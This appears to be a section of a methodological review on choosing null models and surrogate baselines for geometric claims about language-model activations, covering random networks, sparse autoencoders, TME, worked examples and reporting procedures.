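*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to construct such a null model. The methods keep different parts of the network, so they test different claims.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Does the structure require training? |
| Layers random, embeddings trained | Learned word vectors | Do the layers add to what the embeddings contain? |
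| One block random | The rest of the trained network | Does the structure depend on this block? |
| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles | Does the structure depend on particular units? |
| Earlier checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Did the structure appear later in training? |

Rotating the activations can't test a claim about their shape. If X holds the activations and Q is a rotation, then (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The Gram matrix stays the same, so every surrogate has the same PCA plot as the real data. Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual units, because it mixes the units together.

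Randomizing a single block may not remove structure that formed earlier, because the residual stream carries earlier activations past that block. For example, a circle that formed in layer 5 can still be present after a random layer 6. Hedström (2024) describes the same problem in tests of methods that explain a network's output, where information from the intact lower layers still influences the result when only the top layers are random.

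Checking an earlier checkpoint can help separate the effects of simple text statistics from those of later learning. For example, the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied had learned the frequencies of token pairs by about step 900. If a shape was already present in its activations at that step, such statistics would be nearly enough to explain it. Shapes that appeared later could still come from statistics that take longer to learn.

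One random network isn't enough for a comparison, whatever the researcher randomizes. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes the representations of small networks as simplicial complexes, which are shapes built from points, lines, triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. For one architecture, it compares four complexes from a trained network with their counterparts in three untrained ones. The untrained complexes varied strongly in size between random seeds, and five of the 12 were larger than their trained counterparts. With three random networks, the smallest possible p-value for any one comparison is 1/4.

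The results also differ between models. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested models of brain recordings on medical classification tasks, scoring them by area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one task, a pretrained model called BIOT scored 0.836 and a copy with random weights scored 0.835. On another, a model called REVE scored 0.767, compared with 0.574 for its random copies.

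### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Several findings in earlier sections began with dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual scores for these dictionaries depend on whether the model had been trained. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomized versions of each. One version was the model at the start of training. For the other two, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random values of the same mean and variance. They also replaced the embeddings in one of these versions and kept the trained embeddings in the other.

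They sampled 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder. One language model call wrote a description of what activated an entry, and another used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens were the ones that activated it. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across layers. In a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores were close to chance. The random networks therefore scored well without training, but only when each word kept the same vector.

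The trained and untrained networks had different kinds of entries. For layers 16 to 28 of the largest model, Heap and colleagues print eight randomly sampled entries from the trained network and eight from the network at initialization. The untrained network scores slightly higher in this small sample, with an average of 0.87 compared with 0.79, but its entries are mostly specific to one token. For example, one responds to "old" and scores 0.97. They measure this specificity with the entropy of an entry's activation over tokens, which is zero if the entry responds to only one. The average entropy is 0.09 for the untrained entries and 0.52 for the trained ones.

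An entry for a single word is easy to describe, so it gets a high score. A more complex entry can get a low score because its description is bad. One of the trained entries responds to mentions of Procter & Gamble in all the printed examples, but it is described as fragments of words, often function words, and scores 0.71. Heap and colleagues show that a high average score doesn't establish that autoencoders have found learned features, but they don't conclude that autoencoders fail to find them.

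The random networks scored relatively poorly at the smallest model sizes, but the gap between them and the trained networks narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike words, may not be sparse in the input.

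A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accept the results but attribute them partly to the scoring procedure. Later work supports this explanation. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested two language models in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* and found that choices in the scoring procedure account for most of the variance in such scores.

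Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They either fixed parts of it at random values or kept its dictionary vectors close to their random starting points, and trained the rest.

| Measure | Baseline with random parts | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
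| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are not entirely random. The mildest one requires each dictionary vector to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a vector can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any chosen feature, so a good score from that baseline could reflect real learning. Korznikov and colleagues have stronger evidence from artificial data with 3,200 known features. In their more realistic setting, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance.

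Other methods do distinguish trained from random language models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in small groups of raw activation dimensions. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in their random versions. Of 175 features, 11 reached the study's threshold of 0.75 in the random version of Mistral, and none did in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma. The study used only one random seed, so the results don't show how much scores vary between random networks.

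### Why an untrained network is a weak null for shape

Suppose a researcher finds a circle of months in a trained model and none in 999 random networks. The p-value is 0.001, but word co-occurrence alone might still explain the circle. Month vectors are nearly orthogonal in a network with random embeddings, so any model that learns which months are similar will pass this test, whether or not it uses the circle to calculate.

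An untrained network lacks both the covariance that training on text creates and any geometry beyond that covariance. Rejecting it as a null model therefore doesn't show whether a result reflects the covariance alone or additional geometry. The first shuffle tests for rotations in motor cortex had the same flaw.

A p-value from a comparison with random-weight networks has a narrower meaning than it may suggest. The null model is already known to be false, because a trained network's weights are not a random draw from its initial distribution. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, therefore calls its random-weight models a matched reference and not a permutation null. Comparing trained models with them tests whether training improves predictions beyond what the architecture, the tokenizer and a fitted readout already provide.

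An untrained network can instead produce paths that are too smooth. In the untrained control for layer paths, neighbouring layers were more similar than in the trained model. Attention can also make paths over tokens smooth. Small random weights make all attention scores nearly equal, so at position t a head outputs roughly the average of the first t token vectors. If those vectors are unrelated and equally long, the cosine between one average and the next is √(t/(t + 1)), which is 0.995 at t = 100. The head's output therefore follows a smooth path even when the text is a series of random words. A trained model could differ from this null only because its attention is more selective.

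### What random layers preserve

The opposite error is to dismiss a structure because a random network has it too. If W is a matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/m, where m is the number of outputs, then

(Wx) · (Wy) ≈ x · y,

with an error of roughly 1/√m for vectors of length 1. A wide random layer therefore nearly preserves the Gram matrix, and any circle in the input remains a circle in the output. *The Signs Were Always There* attributes the remaining signal in its random models to this effect, since similarities between input embeddings pass through random projections.

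Heap and colleagues argue that a random network can preserve sparse structure in its input. If an activation is x = Dz, where z contains a few active features and D holds their directions, then multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same features are active, so an autoencoder may still find them. In their simulations, random networks also made some inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes to their results with language models.

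Nonlinear layers can preserve a shape too. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For two inputs of equal length with cosine ρ, a wide random layer followed by ReLU gives outputs with cosine

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π.

The layer turns a similarity of 0.5 into 0.61 and a similarity of 0.25 into 0.45. The new similarity depends only on the old one, so if the similarity of two months depended only on their separation before the layer, it still does afterwards. In the earlier example, where similarity halves with each month of separation, the first two components explain 44 percent of the variance before one such layer and 39 percent after it, and the months still form a circle in calendar order.

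A researcher who kept the trained embeddings and randomized the layers could therefore find the circle in both networks. This would show that the circle doesn't require trained layers. It wouldn't show that the circle is an artefact of PCA, because the embeddings learned the order of the months from text. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* makes a similar point about methods that explain a network's output, warning that researchers can read too much into randomization tests if they use them as the main reason to keep or discard a method.

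## Which baselines to report for which claim

A network with random weights is a weak null model for shape, so most geometric claims need other baselines. In the cases so far, similarity between neighbouring points was often enough to produce arches, circles and helix-like curves. Lags, mixing or averaging could produce rotations, grids and right angles.

The null models that revealed these explanations kept the suspected cause and randomized the rest. Ordinary shuffles of conditions or layers removed the simple cause along with the shape, so almost any claim would have passed them. Some claims also passed the null models that kept the suspected cause, including those about rotations in monkey motor cortex and similarity between sibling categories.

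### Claims and their null models

For each claim, the table lists a surrogate and a further test that surrogates can't replace. An asterisk marks a suggestion that doesn't come from a cited study.

| Claim | Simpler explanation | Surrogate that keeps it | Statistic | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch or curve | Nearby points are similar | Random walk, or paths with the same step lengths and correlations* | Variance explained by each leading component | A measurement made without PCA turns at the same point in several runs |
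| Circle | Words' similarities in text follow a cycle | Vectors built from word co-occurrence | Gap between the last item and the first, compared with the other steps* | Swap positions on the circle, with a scrambled circle as a control* |
| Helix | Overlapping hill-shaped features | Simulated hills with the measured widths* | Fit beyond the first full turn | Train towards a helix with the values in the wrong order* |
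| Rotation | Units respond in a fixed order, or their responses are correlated | Covariance-matched permutation, and TME | R² of the rotational fit and of the unrestricted fit | Move the state to another phase and follow it* |
| Low dimension | Few points, smooth paths or correlated units | Random walk with as many points, or Gaussian points with the same covariance* | Components needed for 90 percent of the variance, or nearest-neighbour dimension | Fit the components to the first half of the path and test them on the second |
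| Attractor | The state grows, so a disturbance becomes relatively smaller | A run in which later blocks add exactly what they added before* | Distance between the disturbed and undisturbed paths | Small disturbances in many directions, from several starting points |
| Grid | Each activation contains part of the previous word's vector | Random vectors mixed with their neighbours' vectors | Cosine with the smoothest patterns on the grid | A task that copying can't solve |
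| Right angles | The parent's average includes the child's words | Shuffled word vectors in the same categories | Cosine from separate samples of words | Keep all forms of a word in the same sample* |

Which surrogate to use for a claim of low dimension depends on how the dimension was measured. A nearest-neighbour estimate can be compared with Gaussian points that have the same covariance as the data. Those points can't test a count of principal components, because on average they need the same number of components as the data, so the count has to be compared with the random walk.

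A claim may need a separate surrogate for each simple property that could explain the result. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) tests whether a text visits particular directions of meaning in bursts. It compares the text with the same words in random order, and with a sequence that matches the long-range memory of the text's word ranks. Neither reproduced the bursts, which the paper presents as evidence that the order of visits matters. The first comparison is a weak test because a random order has no memory. The second matches only one number for the whole sequence, so ordinary similarity between neighbouring words could still explain the bursts. A surrogate that keeps the autocorrelation along each direction would test that explanation.

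### A reporting procedure

1. Fix the statistic, layer, token positions and number of components before looking at the test data.
2. List the simpler properties already known to be present, and build surrogates that keep all of them.
3. Rerun the whole analysis on every surrogate, including preprocessing, PCA and any search for the best result.
4. Report the real value, the median and 95th percentile of the surrogates, the number of surrogates and the p-value.
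5. Plant the claimed structure in artificial data at several strengths, and report how often the test finds it.

The first three steps extend the advice of Schreiber and Schmitz and the practice of the CANNs toolkit. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) has a convenient way to do the first step when the best layer isn't known in advance. It sets aside a fifth of the training data, uses it to choose a layer, and scores that layer once on the test data. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* labels any analysis that reports results for the best-scoring layer as descriptive. A paper on geometry could use the same label for its analysis of a loop that its researchers noticed while looking through plots.

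The percentiles in the fourth step are a suggestion. Readers need them because a tiny effect can have a tiny p-value. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) measured how far the six leading directions of word displacements overlap between models from different families. The overlap was 0.698, compared with 0.025 after shuffling the words. But shuffling also destroyed the information about which words had large displacements. Keeping the size of each word's displacement and randomizing only its direction gave a surrogate overlap of 0.636. The remaining difference of 0.063 (95 percent interval 0.056 to 0.070) was clearly above zero but only about 9 percent of the original overlap.

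*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) recommends measuring known positive cases before trusting a test's result. One test checked whether the direction along which a model decides to refuse a request lies within a three-dimensional subspace for moral content. At the last token before the answer in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions with the same covariance was 0.557. The known moral directions failed the test, so a low score for refusal would not have been evidence that refusal is unrelated to moral content.

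Activations at this token effectively vary in only about 15 dimensions, so a random direction among them has a typical overlap of √(3/15) ≈ 0.45 with a three-dimensional subspace, about the same as the known moral directions. Planting a structure at several strengths tells you more than testing a known case, because it also shows the weakest structure the test can detect.

### Applying TME to activations

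TME can be adapted to a language model by treating layers or tokens as time, units as neurons, and prompts as conditions. The adaptation below is a proposal, except where a source is cited.

For paths over tokens, every prompt must contribute the same number of tokens, and the tokens should be matched across prompts, for instance by their position counted from the end of the question. It is best to leave out the first token because its activations are often extreme. If the analyst subtracts the path averaged over prompts and adds it back at the end, the test applies only to differences between prompts.

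The next step is to reduce the number of units, because 100 prompts and 32 layers give only 3,200 activations, too few to estimate the covariance of 4,096 units. Keeping 50 principal components leaves a table of 160,000 numbers, and TME has to solve for only 182 eigenvalues. The analyst should choose the number of components by a fixed rule and repeat the test with half and twice as many. If the main analysis includes its own PCA, the analyst must refit that PCA to each surrogate.

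A relative error shows whether the surrogates' covariances match the real ones. For each covariance matrix, it is the size of the difference between the average over surrogates and the real matrix, divided by the size of the real matrix. This error should roughly halve whenever the number of surrogates quadruples. If it levels off, the surrogates have the wrong covariances.

The covariance of the units within each layer is also worth comparing, since TME doesn't aim to preserve it. TME combines the same unit patterns with every layer, but a transformer's strongest directions can change with depth. A claimed rotation could pass the test merely because of that change. Restricting the analysis to layers whose strongest directions are similar would reduce the problem, and the matched-step null for layer paths is an alternative.

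### Units with extreme values

A few units with very large activations can make any null model based on covariance useless. Reblitz-Richardson measured this in three models. The effective dimension in the table is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. It equals the number of dimensions if they all have the same variance, and falls to 1 if one direction has all the variance.

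| Model | Variance in the largest unit | Cosine between random directions, 95th percentile | Effective dimension | After standardizing each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 1.4% | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0.90 | 1.5 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 0.995 | 1.0 | 39 |

In Qwen, random directions drawn with the covariance of the real activations nearly all point the same way. Two real directions would need a cosine above 0.995 to stand out, so the test has almost no power. Reblitz-Richardson recommends dividing each unit by its standard deviation, then checking whether the result holds when every unit with more than 5 percent of the variance is removed instead.

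The two corrections can give conflicting results. In one test, the refusal direction scored 0.20 after standardization, above its controls at 0.10. With the large units removed, it scored 0.21, below its controls at 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no correction can fix such data, and that the researcher needs a different token position or prompt format.

Standardizing a unit's activations doesn't make them Gaussian. Suppose a unit is 0 at 99 tokens and 100 at one token. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 9.95, so after standardization its largest value is still almost ten standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian surrogate will practically never contain such a value. Comparing each unit's largest standardized value in the real data with its largest in the surrogates would reveal the mismatch.

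One possible remedy borrows from amplitude-adjusted phase randomization. After converting the surrogate components back to units, the analyst rearranges each unit's real values to follow the rank order of its surrogate values. This restores the extreme values but changes the covariances, so the analyst has to check them again. If they no longer match those of the real data, corrected Fisher randomization is a safer choice.

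### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher suspects that activations rotate as they pass through a 32-layer model. The researcher records the last token of 100 prompts at every layer and keeps 50 components. There are 21 possible windows of 12 consecutive layers, and the researcher fits a purely rotational rule to each. Layers 9 to 20 give the best fit, with an R² of 0.46. The researcher then makes three comparisons, each with 199 surrogates:

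| Surrogate and analysis | Median R² | 95th percentile | Surrogates at or above 0.46 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts shuffled separately for each component, layers 9–20 only | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.005 |
| TME, layers 9–20 only | 0.31 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.01 |
| TME, best of the 21 windows | 0.38 | 0.48 | 15 | 0.08 |

The shuffle destroys the correlations between components, so its p-value provides little evidence about rotation. TME keeps the covariances and raises the median fit from 0.08 to 0.31. Searching all the windows in every surrogate raises it to 0.38. Only the p-value from this last test, (1 + 15)/(1 + 199) = 0.08, accounts for the researcher's search across windows.

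To measure power, the researcher generates new TME datasets, adds a circular path to each prompt, and builds fresh surrogates for each dataset because the added paths change the covariances. The paths share a plane but have different sizes and starting phases. The test detects the rotation in 12 of 100 datasets when the rotation accounts for 5 percent of the variance, in 45 at 10 percent, and in 88 at 20 percent.

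The paper can then report that the best rotational fit was 0.46, that surrogates with the same covariances, put through the same search, had a median fit of 0.38, and that p was 0.08. It can add that the test would probably have detected a planted rotation accounting for a fifth of the variance, but would usually have missed one accounting for a twentieth. This is more useful than reporting either that the activations rotate (p = 0.01) or that they don't.

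### Giving the null the same search

A search through many candidates can find a high score by chance. Suppose a researcher scores 100,000 directions and compares the best one with the best of 500 random directions. If the candidates are no better than random, each of the 100,500 directions is equally likely to score highest, so the researcher's best direction will beat the best random one with probability 100,000/100,500, or 99.5 percent. A fair comparison would use the best of 100,000 random directions and repeat the whole search for each surrogate.

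A search can also be hidden in a method's choice of axes. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that the effect of steering a model has a cylindrical structure around each prompt. Steering means adding a vector to the activations so that the output expresses a chosen concept, such as C++ syntax. For each prompt, they optimized 20 steering vectors to make a target sentence more likely, with increasing limits on the vectors' length. They ran PCA on the 20 vectors, used the first component as the axis of a cylinder and the next two as the plane around it, and measured the loss at points throughout the cylinder. Some sectors around the axis had consistently lower loss than others.

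As a control, they repeated the measurement in Gemma-2B with random directions in place of the three components.

| Loss | Optimized cylinder | Random cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 3.43 | 1.16 |
| Range along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Range around the axis | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that only meaningful directions produce a structured loss, but they built the random cylinder without the optimization or the PCA. They optimized for vectors that change the loss, so the loss should vary more along those vectors than along random directions, whatever the geometry.

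We should also expect sectors around almost any axis. A smooth loss changes approximately linearly over short distances, so on a circle of radius r it is lowest on one side and highest on the opposite side. Its range is 2r times the length of the gradient's projection onto the circle's plane. For a random plane in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, that projection is typically only √(2/2048), or about 3 percent, of the gradient's length. The random cylinder could therefore look flat simply because so little of the gradient lies in the plane of its circle.

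The variance explained by the axis has a similar problem. The first component explained 79 percent of the variance among the optimized vectors, but all 20 optimizations started from multiples of one vector. Those starting points lie on a line, so the first component would have explained 100 percent of their variance before any optimization. A fairer control would run the same optimization, PCA and measurement with target sentences that express no concept. If the same axis and sectors appeared, overlapping concepts wouldn't be needed to explain them.

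### Matched-spectrum randomization

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, ran their null model through the whole pipeline. They tested whether the covariance of a model's unembedding vectors helps to carry a concept, such as the difference between male and female, from one language to another. Their method whitens the concept's vector with the source language's covariance, rotates it to fit the target language and undoes the whitening with the target's covariance. It then measures the cosine between the result and the target language's own vector for the concept.

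Whitening could help because the covariance's eigenvectors have special meaning, or merely because it weakens directions with large variance. To separate these explanations, they replaced the covariance matrix with

Σ_fake = VΛVᵀ,

where Λ contains the real eigenvalues and V is a random rotation. The fake matrix has the same spectrum as the real one but unrelated eigenvectors. They repeated the entire analysis with five random seeds on 17 models and four language pairs, which gave 68 combinations.

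| Covariance used for whitening | Combinations in which it beat alignment without whitening | Average gain in cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 50.3% | 0.0009 |
| Fake | 51.0% | 0.0010 |

The difference between the two versions had a p-value of 0.95. This is a well-controlled negative result, and judging by the figures, any advantage of the real eigenvectors is unlikely to exceed about 0.01 in cosine. Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit of whitening to its effect on the spectrum, but there was hardly any benefit, and both versions beat plain alignment only about half the time.

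Matched-spectrum randomization works here because it rotates the covariance while keeping the concept vectors fixed, which breaks the relation between them. It would also suit a claim that a circle or a rotation lies in a model's high-variance directions, since it would show how often an unrelated basis with the same eigenvalues gives the same result.

### Comparison with the dead-salmon workflow

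*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a more general reporting procedure. Authors first state which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They then report how much error the best explanation leaves, whether others fit equally well, how uncertain the result is and which null models they tested. Finally, they say whether their claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Under this proposal, authors should state the null models, uncertainty and scope in every case, but they need not use the paper's mathematical notation.

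The two procedures agree on most points, but the dead-salmon paper's examples of null models don't include surrogates that keep the covariances of trained activations. For geometric claims, its list also needs the surrogates in the table above.

Requiring a search for other explanations that fit equally well is a useful addition to surrogate tests. The dead-salmon paper illustrates this with a small system that outputs 1 if either of two internal copies of the input is 1. A circuit containing only the first copy reproduces the outputs perfectly, as does one containing only the second. Forcing each copy to 1 in turn while the input is 0 rules out both circuits, because the output becomes 1 each time.

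If seven activations, one for each day of the week, could form either a circle or seven separate clusters, neither rejecting a null model nor swapping one day for another shows which shape is correct. A paper should then report both shapes and describe an experiment that would distinguish them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. The exemption is reasonable for a first report of an unexpected shape, as long as the report labels the result as exploratory and doesn't describe the shape as part of the model's computation.

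### The cost of surrogates

Most surrogates for activations take little computing time, because they use stored activations and don't require running the model again. The worked example uses three strengths of planted rotation, with 100 datasets per strength and 199 surrogates per dataset, which requires about 60,000 analyses. If each analysis takes a tenth of a second, the whole power calculation takes less than two hours. Retraining a model many times takes far longer, but few geometric claims need it.

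*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the test is valid with any number of surrogates, and that 20 are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Using so few makes the test less sensitive, though. Suppose that 2 percent of all possible surrogates would match or exceed the real value. With 20 surrogates, the result is significant only if none does, which happens 67 percent of the time. With 199 surrogates, up to nine can match or exceed it, and the result is significant about 99 percent of the time.

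A power calculation can also save computing time. Reblitz-Richardson considered repeating an inconclusive experiment on Llama with more prompts. A calculation from stored results gave a confidence interval of −2.3 to 4.9 for the ratio of interest. The model already refused almost every harmful prompt, so the measure could barely rise, and no feasible number of extra prompts would have settled the question.

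### Null models that are too strict

When a measurement fails a test against a strict null model, the properties kept by the surrogate are enough to explain the measured value. This doesn't show that the proposed structure is absent or unimportant, and researchers who read it that way can discard real structure, such as a dynamical system that itself produces the correlations the surrogate keeps.

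Reporting a series of surrogates, from weak to strict, shows how the fit changes as more structure is preserved. In the worked example, the median fit for layers 9 to 20 was 0.08 after the shuffle and 0.31 with the covariances restored. Whether a reader counts that difference as evidence depends on whether they consider the covariances part of the dynamics or a simpler explanation.

Planted structures also show when a null model is too strict to be useful. If the test detects a strong planted circle in only about 5 of 100 datasets, its detection rate is no higher than its false-positive rate. The surrogates probably contain the circle too, so a high p-value for the real data is uninformative. The analyst should then choose a surrogate that preserves less of the data's structure, or use an intervention.

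The wording of a claim determines how strict the null model should be. Permuting the labels is enough to support the claim that a model's activations put the months in calendar order. A paper that claims the model arranges the months in a way that its training text doesn't explain has to compare the activations with vectors built from that text. A paper that claims the model calculates with the circle of months needs an intervention that would fail if the months were in the wrong places on the circle.
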